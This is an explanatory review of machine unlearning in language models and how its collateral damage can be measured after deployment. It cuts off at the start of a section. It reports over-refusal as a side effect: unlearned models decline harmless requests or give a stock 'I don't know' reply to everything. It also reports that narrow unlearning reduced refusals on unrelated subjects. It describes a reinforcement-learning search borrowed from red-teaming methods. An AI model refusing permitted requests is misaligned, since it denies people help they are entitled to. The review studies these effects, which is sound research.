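# Detecting Collateral Damage from Machine Unlearning After Deployment

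## What unlearning does and what counts as collateral damage

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or abilities. Interest in it began with privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, and researchers asked how this could apply to a model already trained on that data. Copyright disputes added another motive. More recently, researchers and developers have considered unlearning as a way to remove hazardous abilities, such as help with making pathogens, from otherwise useful models.

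Unlearning can also cause collateral damage, the unintended loss of other knowledge or abilities. A model that has unlearned virology may get worse at ordinary biology, or at something less closely related. Developers check for this damage before release with fixed benchmarks (sets of test questions that stay the same for every model), but a benchmark detects only the losses its questions cover. Any other damage is still present when people start using the model.

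### Weights, records and retraining

A language model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training processes a vast amount of text in small batches, adjusting the weights slightly after each one to make the correct continuation more probable. A sentence containing someone's phone number therefore leaves many tiny adjustments, mixed with those from every other sentence, rather than an entry that an engineer could look up.

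Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast a model with a database, where an operator can find an entry and delete it. They also point to information that no single document contains. In their example, a model learns from one training sentence that Carlos will attend a party at Susan's home on Thursday, and from another that she lives in Philadelphia. The model may well produce the conclusion that Carlos will be in Philadelphia that day. Either sentence is easy to delete from the training data, but nobody knows how to find the conclusion in the weights and remove it.

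The direct remedy is to delete the unwanted documents and train a new model on what remains. If D is the training data and F the forget set (the examples whose influence has to go), the new model trains on D without F. Exact unlearning is any procedure that gives the same result as this retraining. "Same" refers to probabilities, because training involves chance and two runs on identical data end with different weights. So Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, require the whole distribution of possible models to match, and agreement on a finite list of prompts does not count. Approximate unlearning relaxes the condition to

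Dist(unlearned, retrained) ≤ τ

where Dist is some measure of the distance between the two distributions and τ is a tolerance that somebody has to choose.

Retraining a large model for every deletion request takes too much compute. A scheme called SISA splits the data into N parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models answer jointly. A deletion then requires retraining only one of them, and *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) puts the compute for this at 1/N of full retraining. But developers have to use SISA from the start, because they can't apply it to a model that has already learned from all its data at once.

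### How the approximate methods work

Approximate methods start from the finished model and train it a little further. According to Xu and colleagues, most of the methods that work by optimisation try to make a sum of this form small:

J = λ_f · L_f + λ_r · L_r + γ · Ω

L_f is a removal term, which falls as the forget set loses influence on the model. L_r is the ordinary training error on the retained set, which contains examples of what the model should keep. Ω is an optional penalty for moving away from the original weights, and the three multipliers weight the terms. In practice, the retained set is often a modest sample meant to represent everything else the model learned. Only the optional penalty directly protects whatever the sample leaves out, so collateral damage is likely to begin there.

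Gradient ascent is the simplest choice of L_f. It reverses the normal training procedure to raise the model's error on the forget set instead of lowering it. The error has no upper limit, so the updates don't weaken on their own, and a run that goes on too long can destroy the model's ability to produce coherent text.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts a technique that developers use to teach models which of two answers people prefer. It treats the forget-set answers as dispreferred and uses no preferred answers. Unlike gradient ascent, NPO pushes an answer's probability down less strongly as the answer becomes less probable than it was in the original model. The weight on this push starts at 1. With the method's tuning constant at 1, the weight drops to about 0.18 when an answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability.

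Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes and passes to later layers. It trains the model so that, at a chosen layer, the activations for forget-set text move towards a fixed random direction while those for retained text stay close to the original model's. The later layers then receive little useful information when the removed subject comes up. The model can also perform worse on text that only resembles the forget set, if that text produces similar activations.

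Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that none of these methods counts as machine unlearning. They would reserve the term for removing a precisely specified forget set, with success judged against a retrained model. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of likely outputs, and RMU-style methods as obfuscation. Most of the literature uses the term more loosely. The definition matters for collateral damage because it determines what a model should resemble after unlearning.

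With all these methods, pushing harder on the forget set generally does more damage elsewhere. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) tests unlearning as a way to make code-writing models drop outdated library functions. In one of its four test groups, a Qwen2.5 model started with a match score of 34.27 for outdated calls and 10.73 for their current replacements. Gradient ascent cut the outdated score to 2.44, but the current score also fell, to 1.11. NPO was gentler, lowering the outdated score only to 17.90 while the current score rose to 14.08. Gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on retained examples to the ascent, avoided this tradeoff, with scores of 6.28 for outdated calls and 25.03 for current ones. This is probably because the retained examples taught what the second score measures. The result is encouraging for skills a developer thinks to include in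 the retained examples, but it doesn't show what happened to other skills.

The usual explanation for collateral damage is that knowledge in a model is entangled. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that this makes the effect of a removal on other knowledge hard to predict, and that unlearning can also weaken a model's other safety measures. In experiments described by Ai2, the institute behind the open Olmo models, facts that appeared more often in the training data were harder to erase. The same experiments found that a model could count as successfully unlearned by one measure but not by another, which makes it harder to judge how much forgetting was achieved for a given amount of damage.

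### Filtering, output filters and what providers use

Two other techniques serve similar purposes and are often also called unlearning. The first, training-data filtering, removes material before training so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes several models with 6.9 billion weights that were trained on data with biothreat-related text filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering can also cause collateral damage, since much scientific knowledge has both good and bad uses, and it can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

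An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's answers before the user sees them, without changing the weights. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the model generates the molecular formula for the smallpox virus and the filter withholds it. A filter can block harmless answers by mistake, which may look to users much like a damaged model. An engineer can adjust or switch off a filter in minutes, but undoing a change to the weights requires restoring the old model or training again.

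Providers appear to rely mostly on these alternatives. In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, brought together academic specialists and data protection regulators. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) reports that the group agreed developers were not yet routinely deploying exact or approximate unlearning, and that most chose suppression filters instead. Fear of side effects was among the reasons. For example, the experts said that removing bioweapons knowledge might lower performance on science topics, or even on essay writing, although the summary gives no measurement of this. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), which describes practice among the leading developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists targeted unlearning as an exploratory method and notes that developers rely more heavily on measures they apply after deployment.

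Both documents are more than a year old, and the evidence for 2026 covers individual providers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes language models whose dangerous knowledge sits in modules that an operator can delete. The work was a collaboration with Anthropic but, according to the paper, "has not been applied to production models at Anthropic". The paper lists refusal training, classifiers that reject dangerous queries, and restricted access as the defences that AI companies already use. Anthropic mentions data cleaning and filtering during training for Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI also removed hazardous biosecurity material before training its open-weights model, reusing filters from GPT-4o, according to the model card quoted in Fortune (2025).

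The most interesting statement is in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, where the company wrote that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. This was a deliberate attempt to reduce an ability in a released commercial model. It could have involved filtering, unlearning or something else, but the announcement does not specify the method. Companies generally disclose little about such matters, and a researcher interviewed by Fortune called them "incredibly secretive". None of these statements identifies a large product that contains unlearned weights, but with so little disclosure, we cannot conclude that none exists.

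### Damage compared with what

Collateral damage from unlearning can be judged by comparing the unlearned model with either the original model or the model that retraining without the forget set would have produced. The same failure can count as damage in one comparison but not in the other.

Suppose a regional newspaper objects that a model reproduces its articles, and the provider unlearns the newspaper's archive. The original model could tell users what year a certain footbridge opened, a fact that only this newspaper ever printed, but the unlearned model cannot. This is collateral damage compared with the original model, because users have lost a fact that nobody had complained about. It is not damage compared with a model retrained without the archive, since that model would not know the date either. If the unlearned model also can no longer name the river under the bridge, which hundreds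 of other sources mention, that is damage under both comparisons.

Yoon and colleagues take the retrained model as the right standard. In one of their cases, a model improved at mathematics by training on reasoning examples its developer had no permission to use. If the retrained model would lack the improvement, correct unlearning must remove it, even if customers liked it. Unlearning should preserve any ability that the retrained model would have kept.

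For data deletion, comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set seems the cleaner test. That comparison is mostly unavailable after release, since the point of unlearning was to avoid the cost of retraining. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller-scale retraining study or a saved copy of the model from before the forget set entered training. Requests to remove an ability are harder to test this way, because there is no definite list of documents to leave out for something like "knowledge of how to build a weapon". Liu notes that even when the documents are known, nobody can predict how a retrained model would respond to unfamiliar questions. So investigators of a deployed model usually have the original to compare it with, and they have to argue about which losses retraining would also have caused.

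Some losses are intended, and deciding which ones is a matter of policy. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry. If the provider never wrote down an answer, nobody can classify a chemistry teacher's complaint as intended loss or collateral damage. Xu and colleagues ask for three limits to be declared before anyone judges the result: a maximum for how much of the target remains, a minimum for retained ability, and a maximum for change outside the target. The last two differ because a model can solve as many problems as before and still give altered answers about unrelated people.

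A new version of a product may also include further training or a new system prompt (the standing instructions a provider places before each conversation), and some answers will get worse for reasons unrelated to unlearning. Comparing the old product with the new one shows only the combined effect of all these changes. Isolating the effect of unlearning requires a third model that received every other change but skipped the unlearning step. The provider could make such a model, but an outsider almost never has one.

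### What an average hides

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 10 of them about fungi. The original model gets 800 right, including all 10 about fungi. After unlearning, the model fails every fungi question and answers the rest as before, so its overall score drops from 80% to 79%. Two models of equal ability, each tested on its own random 1,000 questions, would often differ by more than a point through chance alone, so the overall scores would give a reader no reason to suspect damage.

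Matching the answers question by question is better. If each changed answer were equally likely to go either way, ten turning from right to wrong and none from wrong to right would be a split so lopsided that it would occur only about once in 500 trials. But a real update also changes other answers in both directions. If 30 more turn wrong and 30 others turn right, the total is 40 losses against 30 gains, and chance alone produces a gap at least that wide more than a quarter of the time. Sorting the questions by topic would reveal the losses on fungi, but only if someone had thought to make fungi a topic.

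The benchmark may also have no questions on the topic. If one request in 100,000 concerns the topic, a benchmark of 1,000 questions drawn at random from users' requests has about a 1% chance of including at least one. A service that handles ten million requests a day would get about a hundred on that topic.

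## Controlled measurements of where the damage falls

An average score can hide failures on ten fungi questions, so anyone checking a deployed model needs some idea of which topics to examine separately. Several laboratory studies have measured how damage changes with distance from the removed material. In most of them, the damage is worst close to that material and weaker further away, but how far it spreads depends heavily on the unlearning method. All of this evidence comes from small open models and image classifiers that researchers altered for study, not from released products.

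### Questions at every distance from the target

Developers usually test an unlearned model on questions about the target and on a general exam such as MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and professional subjects. Someone who has removed knowledge of anthrax then learns how the model does on anthrax and on law or history, but little about flu or vaccines. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, set out to measure this middle ground. For any topic c, they take the loss of accuracy

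Δ(c) = accuracy of the original model on c − accuracy of the unlearned model on c

and average it over all topics at the same distance from the target. The result is a curve with one value for each distance, which they call the ripple effect.

They started with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 named the main topic of each question, which gave 584 different seed topics. A search program then ranked the 1,000 English Wikipedia articles closest to each seed by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Claude extracted five to ten facts from each article and used them to write five questions, each with one right answer and three plausible wrong ones. The same article often ranked near several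 seeds, so the roughly 2.7 million entries contained 352,961 different questions. Every rank has at least about 2,600 questions.

For influenza B virus, the first ten ranks include influenza A and the H3N2 strain. Herd immunity and DNA sequencing appear between ranks 250 and 500, and articles beyond that are unrelated. Some rankings are odd, such as the one for the herbicide Agent Orange, where the nearest article is about a music album. The same rank can also mean different distances for different seeds, since an article at rank 400 may still be close to influenza while one at rank 50 may already be far from a less documented subject. For their main results, Rinberg and colleagues therefore measure distance by embedding similarity instead of rank.

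Crowd workers gave more than 5,200 responses to check the construction. When shown one article from the first ten ranks and one from much further out, they picked the closer one 85–97% of the time, but they did no better than chance when both were distant. They answered 71–76% of the generated questions correctly with the extracted facts and 46–48% without them. So the questions depend on the facts, and the distances are reliable as broad bands.

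### How far the damage reached

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using altered models published by another research group. Three were gradient difference, RMU, and RMU with added training against attacks on the model's activations. Of the other five, representation noising pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise, and representation rerouting turns them towards unrelated directions. PB&J removes the directions in the activations that carry the unwanted concept. ELM trains the model to imitate one without knowledge of the subject, and TAR trains it to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge.

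The original model's accuracy stayed high at every distance from the target. All eight unlearned models lost accuracy near the target, and most recovered further away. ELM recovered smoothly, while gradient difference and TAR caused steep losses at every distance. Rerouting and PB&J left accuracy on remote topics close to the original model's. The paper concludes that all eight methods caused non-trivial losses on remote topics, which fits poorly with its description of these two. An earlier evaluation of the same methods found only minimal loss on MMLU.

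These comparisons use the original model as the baseline, so retraining without the target material may also have caused some of the drop in performance on topics close to the target. This matters less for remote topics, where a model retrained without bioweapons material would presumably do as well as the original.

Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the shape of the curve depends on the unlearning method, not the model. They repeated the ELM test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B and got nearly identical curves. The claim is well supported for ELM, but for RMU it rests on one additional model, Zephyr, and it is untested for the other six methods. If it holds, a provider could map the damage on a small model before choosing what to monitor on a large one. The damage also depends on when training stops. Over eight saved checkpoints, RMU's accuracy fell steadily, while ELM's dropped sharply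 and then partly recovered.

Performance fell much more on the WMDP questions than on generated questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues think the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concept. That is plausible, but the two sets of questions come from different writers, and workers checked the quality of only the generated ones, so some of the gap may reflect different kinds of question.

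The answer key is also unbalanced, with C correct in 44.1% of the generated questions and A in only 10.2%. This imbalance cancels out only if unlearning doesn't change how the model guesses, although Rinberg and colleagues argue that giving both models the same questions is enough. Two models that had lost the same knowledge could score 44% and 10% if one always chose C and the other always chose A. I would therefore trust the broad patterns more than small differences between methods.

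### Why nearby knowledge changes

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, use the arithmetic of the update to explain why damage decays with distance from the forget set. They define collateral forgetting as worse predictions on examples outside the forget set, where a retrained model would have preserved the predictions. They call it localized when it concentrates on examples that the model represents similarly to the forget set.

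Their simplest case is linear regression, where the model predicts a number by taking the inner product of an input x and its weights θ (multiply matching entries and add the results). Suppose the forget set is one point, with input x_f and an error e, the prediction minus the recorded value. A gradient-ascent step of size η on the squared error changes the weights to

θ_new = θ + 2η · e · x_f

so the prediction at any other input x_q shifts by

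2η · e · ⟨x_q, x_f⟩

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Take a step size of 0.1 and an error of 0.5. At a point whose inner product with the forget point is 0.9, the prediction shifts by 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. At an orthogonal point, where the inner product is 0, it doesn't move at all.

If x_f has length 1, the prediction there shifts by 0.1 and its error grows from 0.5 to 0.6. Each step starts from a larger error than the last, so the shifts grow by 20% per step. After ten steps, the error on the forget point is about 3.1, and the prediction at the neighbour with inner product 0.9 has moved by about 2.3.

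Dolgova and Stich then compare the result with retraining. On average, the extra squared error at a retained point is

⟨x_q, x_f⟩² · c · σ²

plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n training examples. Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, and c depends on the forget point and on the number and size of the steps, but not on x_q. Because the inner product enters as a square, a point at 0.9 suffers nine times the extra error of a point at 0.3. The proof assumes a single deleted point, normally distributed inputs and more examples than input dimensions. A language model satisfies none of this neatly, so the result explains why damage should cluster without predicting how much a real model will suffer.

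They also analyse a simple classifier that unlearns by training on random labels for the forget set, together with ordinary training on the full retained set. In the limit, this classifier agrees with the retrained model on every retained example, but it can still disagree on new inputs that partly overlap with the forget examples. A provider that tests only on the retained set could therefore find no damage even though the model gives wrong answers to users' new questions near the removed topic.

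Their image experiments show how large the hidden loss can be. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, and unlearned half of the training pictures of couches. Accuracy, in per cent and averaged over five runs, was:

| Model | All test pictures | Test pictures of couches | Retained training pictures of couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the deleted pictures | 72.1 | 49.6 | 99.7 |
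| Gradient ascent | 69.6 | 31.0 | 66.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5 | 32.0 | 74.6 |
| Local teacher distillation | 70.8 | 43.0 | 97.4 |

Influence unlearning, which estimates the deleted examples' effect on the weights and subtracts it, scores 0.6 points below retraining on the whole test set but 17.6 points below on couches. Couches make up only a hundredth of the test set, so that loss contributes less than 0.2 points to the overall gap. Dolgova and Stich's own method, local teacher distillation, avoids most of the damage. It replaces random labels for the forget set with labels from a small model trained on retained pictures similar to the deleted ones.

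They choose how many similar pictures to use with a check that needs no retrained model. They copy the original model, take one gradient-ascent step on the forget set, sort the retained examples by similarity to that set, and see in which similarity bands accuracy falls. They use the check only to tune their method, but before releasing the changed model, a provider could use it to list topics to watch.

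The examples most similar to the forgotten ones aren't always the worst hit, however. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) removed a random eighth of the training pictures from a classifier for CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. For each forgotten picture they found the most similar retained picture of the same class, which gave a test set of 4,575. They tested a baseline method that resets the weights most important to the forget set and then trains again on the retained set. On these close neighbours, it fell 0.31 points short of retraining, compared with 0.49 points on all retained pictures and 2.58 points on new test pictures.

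Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that close neighbours sit among many similar pictures and are easy to relearn, unlike rare pictures. Choosing the forget set at random may also matter, because it leaves no particular subject for the damage to surround. The larger gap on new pictures also fits Dolgova and Stich's analysis, because the method's retraining data included the neighbours. Tests for collateral damage should therefore use questions that the unlearning procedure never trained on.

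### Damage in distant subjects

RippleBench concerns a single removed subject, whereas Su, Shah and Le (2026) varied the subject in *PreUnlearn*. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten clusters by embedding and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They then unlearned each of the 100 sets separately on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used three methods: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own output probabilities.

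They measured damage on the forget set, on other passages from the same cluster, and on passages from the other nine clusters. Their main measure was the ratio of perplexity after unlearning to perplexity before, where higher perplexity means the model predicts a text less well. In all six combinations of model and method, the average ratio was highest for the forget set, lower for other passages from the same cluster, and lowest for the other clusters. The average ratio on the forget set was 12.85 for gradient ascent on Qwen, but between 1.05 and 1.65 for NPO and UNDIAL on both models.

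Higher perplexity need not mean wrong answers, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages for one combination, gradient ascent on Llama:

| Layer | Perplexity, after ÷ before | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 | 9.3 |
| Same domain | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Distant domains | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

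Perplexity on distant subjects more than doubled, but accuracy there fell by only 2.9 points, compared with 3.6 points in the removed subject's own domain. If users ask a million questions and 1% of them fall in that domain, they would lose about 360 correct answers there and about 28,700 elsewhere. A question near the target is more likely to fail, but most failures are far from it because most questions are. These figures come from gradient ascent, an extreme case because it had no retained set to limit the damage. With a method like rerouting, which left remote topics nearly intact in RippleBench, a far larger share of the failures would be near the target.

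### Predicting damage before unlearning

Su and colleagues also asked whether one could predict the damage before running the unlearning. The quantity they predict is

ρ = log(perplexity ratio on the evaluation texts) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

A value of 0 means no damage on the evaluation texts, and 1 means as much damage as on the forget set. The averages in the table correspond to about 0.78 for the same domain and 0.52 for distant domains.

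The predictors use 80 features of the forget set, the evaluation set and the relation between them, such as text length, vocabulary variety and embedding distance. They don't use the unlearned model or any gradients. Su and colleagues trained three kinds of predictor on forget sets from eight clusters and tested them on a ninth, repeating this until each of the nine had been the test cluster. The best predictor explained 82–87% of the variation in five of the six combinations of method and model, and 53% in the sixth, NPO on Qwen. On a tenth cluster held out from this process, the best predictor explained 58–89%.

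Reporting the best predictor's result is generous, because the predictor that did best on the new cluster was often not the one that did best in the rotation. For gradient ascent on Qwen, a random forest explained 87% in the rotation but only 50% on the new cluster, while plain ridge regression went from 79% to 75%. A provider choosing by the rotation results would have picked the random forest.

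The strongest predictor of damage was the distance between the centres of the forget set and the evaluation set in embedding space. Sets that were farther apart had less damage. Features relating the two sets generally mattered more than features of the evaluation set alone. Longer documents in the forget set were also associated with more damage. In a control on Llama, predictions from centre-to-centre geometry alone had a rank correlation with the actual damage of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The full set of features gave 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59, respectively. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models, without explaining the difference. I would rely on the lower figures, which are still high enough to help decide what to check first.

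Su and colleagues present this as a lightweight screening tool because the features take little compute to calculate. But they had to train the predictor on 90 completed unlearning runs for each combination of model and method. That much computation makes sense for a provider that expects many removals from one model, but much less sense for a single removal.

### Personal data follows other lines

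Similarity of subject is a less obvious guide to where the damage falls in personal data, because two people's phone numbers have no subject in common beyond being phone numbers. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model on news articles and publicly released emails from the Enron corporation, then unlearned a fifth of the private details in the emails. Before unlearning, the model gave the correct detail for 14.53% of direct questions. After unlearning by gradient ascent, it did so for 0.49% of questions about details in the forget set and 0.43% of questions about private details outside it.

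This spread is good for privacy, but it means the model also lost records that were not in the forget set. These losses might include public information, such as a company's contact address.

Chen and colleagues tested three possible explanations of which unlisted records the model forgot. Closeness in the network of who emailed whom had almost no correlation with forgetting (about −0.05), and similarity of the model's internal representations had a weak correlation (at most 0.36). The best predictor was gradient similarity, or how much training on two records would push the weights in the same direction. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.73 under gradient ascent and 0.55 under NPO.

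The result for gradient ascent is expected because, for a small step, the change in a model's error on one example is the step size times the inner product of that example's gradient with the forget set's gradient. The linear example above is a special case. Sorting questions by topic may therefore miss damage to isolated facts. The inner product is a better measure, but computing it requires access to the weights, which outsiders usually lack for commercial models.

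### Refusals and other changes in behaviour

An unlearned model can also retain the relevant knowledge but over-refuse, meaning that it declines harmless requests, often because they resemble dangerous ones. For example, a model that has unlearned chemical weapons might refuse to explain which cleaning products are unsafe to mix. A multiple-choice test that records only the model's preferred letter cannot detect this, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity can stay the same while refusal behaviour changes.

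Chen and colleagues' experiments probably include an example of this. They used direct preference optimisation, the technique that NPO adapts, to train the model to prefer a stock reply such as "sorry I don't know" over the private detail. They also had the model write answers to ordinary questions about news articles and scored their word overlap with the correct answers. The score fell from 27.35 for the original model to 9.97 after unlearning a fifth of the private details and 0.00 after unlearning half of them. MMLU accuracy barely changed over the same runs, from 52.59% to 54.21% and 52.31%. The model had most likely learned to give the stock reply to everything, although the researchers didn't sort the failed answers by type.

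A simpler variant, which trained on "I don't know" as the answer to the private questions, kept the news score at 28.95. But it failed to remove the private details, so it is weak evidence that refusals can stay confined to the target.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) evaluated unlearning as a way to align language models with safety requirements and concluded, as their title puts it, that *The gains do not make up for the losses*. In the experiments of *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), removing small open models' refusals on one subject also lowered their refusals on unrelated subjects. A check for collateral damage should therefore include both requests a model ought to refuse and requests it ought to answer.

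### From laboratory models to real use

The main results in these studies come from language models with 3 to 34 billion weights. The general pattern may well hold for larger models, since the ELM curves looked alike from 7 to 34 billion weights, but the amount of damage will probably differ. Chen and colleagues found that the same methods that left most of the Llama model's general abilities intact caused severe losses in GPT-2-Large, an older model. Commercial products also add search tools, system prompts and output filters, any of which could hide a lost fact or cause refusals unrelated to unlearning.

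Generated questions can cover hundreds of topics that no human examiner would have time to test, and anyone can rerun the RippleBench procedure with a new list of seeds. But the procedure inherits Wikipedia's uneven coverage, which leans towards Western subjects. The questions also test whether a model can recognise a fact among four options, whereas users ask it to explain, summarise or fix something. The news scores above show how much performance on the two can differ. The mix of questions also doesn't match what users would ask, since RippleBench has about as many questions at rank 900 as at rank 9. To estimate harm from a damage curve, a provider would have to weight each distance by its share of real requests, as in the example of a million questions.

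These experiments also measure one removal at a time, while a provider answering deletion requests may make many in succession. A distance map can only show which region to examine. The fungi questions might fail because of something specific to fungi, and finding that out requires a search that chooses new questions based on earlier failures.

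## Searching for questions the changed model can no longer answer

This kind of search tests a question on the unlearned model and uses the result to choose the next one. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) built such a search and ran it on four unlearned versions of small open models, none of them a commercial product. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, also published the study under the title *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*.

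### Four conditions for a hole

A question counts as a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The first condition excludes meaningless prompts, which would get a bad answer from any model. The fourth separates unintended from intended loss, but only by what the forget set contains. A provider that unlearns 200 papers on dangerous viruses may also want the model to lose facts those papers don't mention, and this definition would count those losses as damage.

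### Questions built from keywords

Ko and colleagues used two forget sets, one of 50 harmful texts on subjects such as drugs and weapons from the public safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and one of 200 passages from the biology texts that accompany WMDP-Bio. A language model picked four key terms from each harmful text, or five from each biology passage, and wrote a harmless question about each term. For example, it turned instructions for a pipe bomb into questions about pipes in plumbing, detonators in controlled demolition and potassium nitrate in farming.

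This gave 200 questions for the harmful texts, of which 161 survived the filtering described below, and 1,000 for the biology passages, of which 105 survived. Ko and colleagues call these adjacent questions. The language model wrote them without information about how an unlearned model would answer, which matters for interpreting the scores.

### A search that learns from failures

A second language model (Llama-2-7B, called the policy) receives a starting question and writes a new one. The unlearned model answers it, and GPT-4o mini scores the question and answer together. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to write more questions like those that scored highly. The starting questions come from both the forget set and the retained set. The forget-set questions produce failures early, so the policy has something to learn from, and the retained-set questions lead it to different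 subjects.

For a question q and an answer r, the judge's score is

J(q, r) = V × [ G × 10 + (1 − G) × c(q, r) ]

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if not. G is 1 if the answer is gibberish and 0 if not. c ranges from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse answers. An invalid question therefore scores 0 whatever the answer, a valid question with a gibberish answer scores 10, and a valid question with a readable but poor answer might score 7.

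The judge's instructions, printed in an appendix to the paper, use the opposite scale, with 10 for an invalid question and 0 for an answer that is gibberish or unrelated to the question. Subtracting that score from 10 gives the formula, so the training code presumably does this. Under these instructions, a fluent answer on the wrong subject counts as gibberish.

If J were the whole reward, the policy could find one failing question and repeat it. The full reward is therefore

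R = average of [ J + λ₁ · N₁ + λ₂ · N₂ ] − β · KL + λ₃ · H

N₁ is higher when a question shares fewer word sequences with earlier questions, and N₂ is higher when its embedding is less similar to theirs. Both terms come from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), which used them to find varied prompts that provoke harmful output. KL measures how far the policy has moved from a reference version of itself, and penalising it should keep the questions close to ordinary language. H measures the randomness of the policy's output, and rewarding it encourages the policy to keep exploring. The λ's and β set the weight of each term.

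Ko and colleagues kept every question that scored 10 during this training. They then used GPT-4o mini to remove invalid questions and any that a text in the forget set could help to answer. Finally, they removed near-duplicates and chose a subset about as varied as the adjacent questions. For RMU, the number of questions fell from 1,627 to 359 and then to 75. For the other three methods, between 300 and 350 questions remained. RMU probably lost so many because its biology passages contain a lot of ordinary science that overlaps with harmless questions.

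The filter checks conditions 1 and 4, and the score of 10 covers condition 3, but neither step removes questions that the original model answered poorly. On a scale of 1 to 10, the original models averaged 7.7 on the searched questions for RMU and 5.9 to 6.2 on those for the other methods. One question, about what makes the model feel most alive, hardly tests lost knowledge. However, the original models almost never got the lowest score, so most of the searched questions still show a real change.

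### Scores on the holes and on fixed benchmarks

Ko and colleagues used a published RMU version of Zephyr-7B and applied three other unlearning methods to Mistral-7B-Instruct. LLMU is gradient difference with extra training to give irrelevant answers to the harmful prompts. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs on the retained set. NPOGD adds ordinary training on retained examples to NPO. They ran each of these three methods until the model no longer gave a harmful answer to any prompt in the forget set.

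The table shows the share of questions on which the unlearned model scored 1 out of 10, the lowest possible score, beside its results on fixed benchmarks. ARC-Easy, a school science test, is multiple-choice like MMLU. MT-Bench scores on a scale of 1 to 10 how well a model writes answers to open-ended requests.

| Method | Adjacent questions (%) | Searched questions (%) | MMLU, before → after | ARC-Easy | MT-Bench |
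|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | 0.535 → 0.512 | 0.799 → 0.692 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| GAKL | 75.2 | 89.4 | 0.535 → 0.516 | 0.799 → 0.725 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPOGD | 31.7 | 82.3 | 0.535 → 0.536 | 0.799 → 0.770 | 6.70 → 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 0.585 → 0.574 | 0.813 → 0.812 | 7.26 → 6.96 |

The original models got the lowest score on none of the adjacent questions and on at most 1% of the searched ones. Scores on a fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, stayed the same for RMU and rose for the other three methods. This is not reassuring, because TruthfulQA served as their retained set.

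RMU is the clearest case of benchmarks missing the damage. The model's MMLU score fell by about one point, but it failed completely on 48 of 105 adjacent questions and 74 of 75 searched ones. Ko and colleagues also describe the other methods' benchmark losses as modest, which seems generous. Under LLMU, MT-Bench fell by 24% and ARC-Easy by more than ten points. Either result would have alerted a developer to a problem that MMLU alone would not have revealed.

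Many of the failures look more like a breakdown in writing an answer than a missing fact. Asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model repeated the word "here" over and over. The NPOGD model got stuck on list numbers when asked how to catch a butterfly. The LLMU model often wrote readable sentences about something else. A multiple-choice test may miss these failures, just as it can miss refusals.

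The search is also designed to find this kind of breakdown. A fluent, relevant but wrong answer, such as an incorrect drug dose, scores at most 9, so Ko and colleagues would have discarded the question that produced it. The resulting set of questions may therefore omit the failures a user is least likely to notice.

### When the damage appeared

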